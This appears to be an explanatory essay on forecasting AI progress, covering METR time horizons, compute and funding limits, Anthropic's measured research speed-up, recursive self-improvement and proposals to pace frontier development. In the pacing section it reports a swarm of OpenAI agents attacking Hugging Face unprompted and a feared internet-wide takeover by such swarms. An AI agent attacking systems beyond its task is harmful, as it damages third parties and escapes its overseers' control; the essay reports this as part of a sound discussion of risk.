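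The two-part model took longer to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's old seven-month trend until July 2026 and only then levelled off. By that autumn, METR had measured the best models' time horizon at about a working week on its new tasks. Cotra calculates that the old trend would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, so both forecasts were too low.

Ge and colleagues said they were not offering a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their curve failed, but their main point, that a few years of data cannot rule out a plateau, still holds. However, they also concluded that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear", and they proposed judging the competing models by later data. METR's exponential predicted those data better, though it also underestimated the pace.

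### How much do the longest horizons mean?

Some of METR's later figures are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Todd notes that the longest task took 30 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that there were few long tasks and that METR had often guessed their length. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap equal to more than a year of progress if time horizons double every four months.

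Todd proposed the 80% horizon as a test of whether AI progress was speeding up, because it stays within the measurable range for longer than the 50% horizon. From Anthropic's index, he guessed that Mythos Preview would reach about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and six hours at 80%. METR could say only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about four hours, which is below Todd's guess but well above the one hour he gives for Opus 4.6.

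In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty for AI. Using METR's results for 26 models, they fitted a curve that allowed the added difficulty to vary. Difficulty barely rose as task length increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

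To check this, they fitted their models to some groups of tasks and predicted the results on others. They predicted better than METR's method on all 12 measures they tried, with the largest gains for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Models crossed the flat region, where task length does not predict difficulty, mainly in the GPT-4 era, so progress in those years was less impressive than the chart suggests. The most recent part of the trend is unaffected because length does predict difficulty there. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart after rescaling. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that tasks longer than a day could contain another flat or steep stretch, which METR's usual curve would not reveal.

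Their analysis assumes that the tasks represent real work. On other tasks, the time humans need can be a poor guide to whether AI will succeed. METR found little connection between the two in tests of video understanding, and in 2026 Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

When METR introduced the measure, its summary (2025) noted that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between rapid gains on tests and real-world effects was unclear. METR's tasks require self-contained instructions and results that a program can score, but much ordinary work lacks both.

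OpenAI and Google have since published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own researchers give it. Naam calculates from these figures that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports success rates for two ranges of task length but no 80% horizon. A curve like METR's, drawn through the midpoints of those ranges, gives the last two rows of this table.

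| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes, partly by luck. The calculation uses only two ranges and extends the curve far below both, and Naam raised his figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. But the difference between the last two rows is large. The horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled almost as quickly as on METR's tests at a 50% success rate, while it barely changed at an 80% success rate.

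The slow growth at 80% may be due as much to the requests as to the models. If one request in ten is impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and no gain in ability will take it past 90%. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many requests were impossible.

Part of the gap in task length also comes from whose time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the relevant code may be up to ten times faster. Naam notes that his gaps are larger than ten. But a full tenfold difference would shrink them from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, or one to two doublings. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that benchmark hours differ from working hours than that AI is several years behind the charts.

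OpenAI's figures have weaknesses that could bias them either way. An AI system judged which tasks succeeded. As models improved, researchers may have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. On the other hand, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the months before September needed at least one human intervention. Google's figures cover only one period, so they cannot show a trend.

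Success also varies greatly between kinds of work. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of requests to monitor a model's training but 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. An average horizon can therefore change because researchers ask for different things.

METR's November update partly answers the objection. It includes more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend on checkable tasks continued, so the update supports both Naam's complaint and the people he criticises.

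### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

AI has often reached benchmark results sooner than forecasters expected. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The median superforecaster said 2.3% and the median expert 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute still thought in 2026 that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress.

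People who follow the trends closely have made the same mistake. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. She had set her forecast above the long-run trend in case progress had sped up, but by 5 March she considered it much too conservative. The time horizon of a working week that METR's new tasks implied in November is close to her upper figure, although her forecast was for the older tasks.

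The best-known forecast on the other side is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. AI 2027 predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75%. When members of the team graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as they had forecast.

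By November 2026 observers disagreed about whether the scenario was still too fast, but they were comparing different parts of it with the evidence. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers progress several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Naam says the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. On task length, the scenario was too fast even on benchmarks. Naam reads it as predicting that models would complete tasks that take several months by late 2026, and METR's latest figure is about a week.

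Forecasts that AI would replace people at whole jobs have long been premature. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the deep-learning boom, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. AI had become good at reading many kinds of scan by then, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

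## What could slow or speed up AI progress in the next few years?

Scaling up AI models takes more computing power, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better chips account for some of that growth, but most of it comes from higher spending, and no company's spending can grow faster than the world economy for long.

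### How long can spending multiply?

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, or $17.8 billion a year at that pace. The table shows how soon this spending would reach $1 trillion a year and how soon it would equal current world economic output, about $120 trillion a year.

| Growth in spending per year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to world output |
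|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 10 | 22 |
| 2× | 6 | 13 |
| 3× | 4 | 8 |
| 4× | 3 | 6 |

Anthropic could conceivably triple its spending every year until about 2030, but it could not keep tripling it through 2034, because by then it would be spending everything the world produces.

Compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because chips keep improving. Suppose the compute a dollar buys rises by 40% a year. If spending triples every year, compute grows 4.2-fold a year and takes about five years to grow a thousandfold. If spending rises by only 10% a year, that takes 16 years.

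Lenders may force a slowdown well before the size of the world economy limits AI spending. Világgazdaság reports that AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026. The technology giants that run the largest data centres borrowed $279 billion of this, more than two and a half times their total for 2025. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual borrowing to $1.7 trillion, close to the roughly $2 trillion of bonds that all American companies issued in 2024.

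Some borrowers already face higher costs. The risk premium on debt from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose by 5.57 percentage points in three months. On $10 billion of new debt, that would add $557 million a year in interest. The premium for Oracle, a much larger company, rose by 1.78 points. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast.

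Customers could pay for more of the growth. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from a shift in the mix towards Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

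Suppose one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Todd thinks the crucial question is whether Anthropic can sustain its growth rate once it earns most of the total. Even if it can for a while, revenue has the same limit as spending.

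### Power, chips and data

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined which physical shortage would hold developers back first. They concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and roughly the number that growth of fourfold a year would produce. Electricity was the tightest limit. Chip production would have allowed more than four times as many operations, and was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and by the capacity to package the two together.

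Epoch reached a similar conclusion a year later in *What will AI look like in 2030?*. If the trends of 2025 continued, the leading models of 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and gigawatts of power, which Epoch considered daunting but achievable. In a separate study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

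Scaling up AI training looks much harder after 2030. If a training run drew 10 gigawatts in 2030 and power demand then grew 2.2-fold a year, a run in 2035 would draw more than 500 gigawatts, about the average output of all US power stations today.

Memory was already scarce before 2026. In October 2025 SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said it had sold its entire output for the following year. A memory factory takes years to build, so a shortage can slow the growth of compute for some time, though high prices also give manufacturers a reason to expand.

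Developers may also run short of text to train on. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032. Since then developers have relied more on exercises with answers a computer can check. These are much easier to produce in bulk for mathematics and programming than for management or legal advice. A shortage of text could therefore slow progress in management and legal advice while barely affecting mathematics and programming.

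Few outsiders have seen how close the leading companies are to these limits. METR examined Anthropic's internal records in the autumn of 2026 and found no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold the company back within 12 months. But METR's researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more information, and according to The Indian Express, they were "not confident in our current assessment".

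### Will progress slow from 2027?

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Part of his case, set out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), concerns reinforcement learning (RL), a method developers used to produce reasoning models. In RL, a model attempts many problems and its developers reward it for success. Using charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, Ord estimated that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute improved results about as much as letting the model think for 100 times as long.

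Developers could sustain such increases while RL was a tiny part of training. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute for other training and one for RL, then repeatedly multiplies the RL compute by ten.

| RL compute | Total compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 109 | 1.1× |
| 100 | 199 | 1.8× |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 5.5× |

Even if each tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning (RL) brings a similar gain, the first is almost free but the third costs more than five times the previous budget. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had used about as much compute for RL on its Grok 4 model as for the earlier stage of training. The cheap increases may therefore be over. If so, companies would have to pay for much larger training runs or let models think longer each time someone uses them.

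*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

Others see the same facts as encouraging. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had improved largely without bigger training runs. They took this as a sign that researchers still had clever techniques to find. Ord's figures come from one company's first attempt at reasoning models, and a better method could get more out of the same compute.

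The evidence from 2026 favours the optimists, since Anthropic's models were still improving faster in October than a year earlier. But Ord's forecast is about 2027 and later, so nobody can test it yet.

### One company at double speed

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and had access to test scores for unreleased models, compute records and forecasts for a future model. They published their assessment on 5 November.

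METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence included a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the ECI. In a passage quoted by Zvi, METR said it would not be surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. It tentatively estimated that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae. If AI supplied 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown over time.

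Readers cannot check most of this. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the company by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might show other developers how to go faster.

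METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic makes its judgement somewhat easier to trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case on automated research. It particularly criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and the way the company framed the questions. In November, it said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models.

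The result depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Three of them finished training between July and October. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Zvi says that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

A company can also progress faster while it is catching up with rivals, because it can copy methods that already work. Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public record. If he is right, progress in the industry's best models may have sped up much less than progress in Anthropic's own.

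He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis suggests that much of the speed-up came from faster growth in inputs such as spending. They do not determine how much AI contributed. Their analysis conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it seems to, because Anthropic could have spent more on things other than training compute, such as experiments, staff or data. METR examined several of these inputs, but the redactions hide how it separated their effects from the effect of AI.

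### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
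2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute unchanged, discovering algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months at the higher pace, researchers may need to be about ten times as productive just to maintain it.

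Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure. In informal Slack polls, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and its second step is particularly sensitive to how much Anthropic spent on experiments. If the company tripled its experimental compute beyond the usual growth, it could triple the pace of discovery with three times the labour, since √(3 × 3) = 3, instead of the nine times it would otherwise need. How much credit AI deserves therefore depends on the kind of spending that Imas and Garicano emphasise.

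The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR test in which AI agents achieved much less by themselves. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

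Six AI models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for compute and running costs. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. At best, the agents were cheaper than people only on budgets up to about $3,300.

This is better evidence about AI doing research without people than about research at Anthropic, where employees mostly use AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Models newer than those in the speedrun may also do better.

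### Can the acceleration feed itself?

Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, and "full" recursive self-improvement means AI doing this without human involvement. Cotra says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

That depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is β in Bloom and colleagues' growth equation. Suppose AI does the research, and doubling its capability doubles the available research labour. The table shows how one doubling would change the pace of progress if research depended only on labour, and if it depended equally on labour and experimental compute but compute stayed fixed.

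| β | Only labour matters | Compute matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as for chips) | 74% faster | 23% faster |
| 0.7 | 23% faster | 13% slower |
| 3 (as for the US economy) | 75% slower | 82% slower |

In the middle row, a shortage of compute for experiments is enough to turn an accelerating loop into one that fades. Nobody has a reliable estimate of β for AI research, and the role of compute is also uncertain. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace compute in research. One version of their model implied that it can, while another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best models, implied that each is of limited use without the other.

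In July 2026 METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new model of whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. The answer depends on quantities like those in the table, which can't be estimated from one year of faster progress at one company. That year of progress supports the claim that AI is speeding up research, but forecasting superintelligence within a year requires the stronger assumption that the speed-up will compound.

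### Slowing down on purpose

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over computers across the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

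Amodei proposed three steps:

* AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
* Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
* Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He thought delaying the most dangerous capabilities by "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make models safer. He had seen little point in the pause some people proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones.

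Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips and has an obvious commercial interest in rapid growth. Trump's opposition matters most for the second step, because Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

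OpenAI paused some of its own training during 2026. Anthropic's largest delay came at the end of November, when it moved the start of training for its next major model from that month to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 additional employees moved to safety work, and the company said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

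Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another. The company promised to extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. Earlier in November, Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

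A six-week delay does little to offset a doubling of speed. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and worked at 1.9 times its old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in about 1.7 years.

### How long should a company wait?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would control the overall pace of AI progress and limit full recursive self-improvement. The laws would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and deprive people of great benefits.

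One proposal for limiting recursive self-improvement is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. In the case he considers optimistic, AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement took off, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

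If each of six generations were delayed by the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, the total delay would be 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he wants. This is a maximum, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Häggström's criticism therefore applies much more strongly to what Anthropic has promised than to what Amodei wants governments to require.

Any speed limit on AI also needs a measure of progress. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, as Zvi mentions in a late November newsletter. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI published how the figure had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is easier to compare than a general impression of ability, but a measurement taken before reinforcement learning would miss what the model learned from that training, including much of its reasoning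 skill.

### What competition does to a promise

Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If a company with a three-month lead waited 90 days and its rivals did not, it could lose that lead in one generation of models. If all American companies waited 90 days with each generation, they could lose their lead over China in two to four generations. This explains why Amodei wants laws and international agreements, and why companies are likely to promise less on their own than they recommend for everyone.

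The AI companies resemble Hoffman's evenly matched rulers, who spend most when neither has a clear advantage. Such competition can weaken voluntary promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without defining the fourth in the detail it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and had set broad thresholds for the fourth level.

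Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Anthropic tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate.

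Investors could push AI companies to speed up or slow down. Anthropic was preparing to go public in November, and investors might worry about a company that gives up its lead. But Anthropic spent only 27% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and free users, so slower development could save money. That incentive would disappear if customers moved to a rival with a better model.

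### From plateau to acceleration

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February, considers a wide range of futures plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau if developers run short of data or energy, continue at about its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

Forecasters would probably get more warning of a plateau than of an acceleration. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and lenders publish the interest rates they charge, so outsiders can see many shortages coming. But an acceleration can begin with models that a company has not released. Anthropic's acceleration had been under way for about a year when METR published its assessment, and even then the public saw only part of the evidence.
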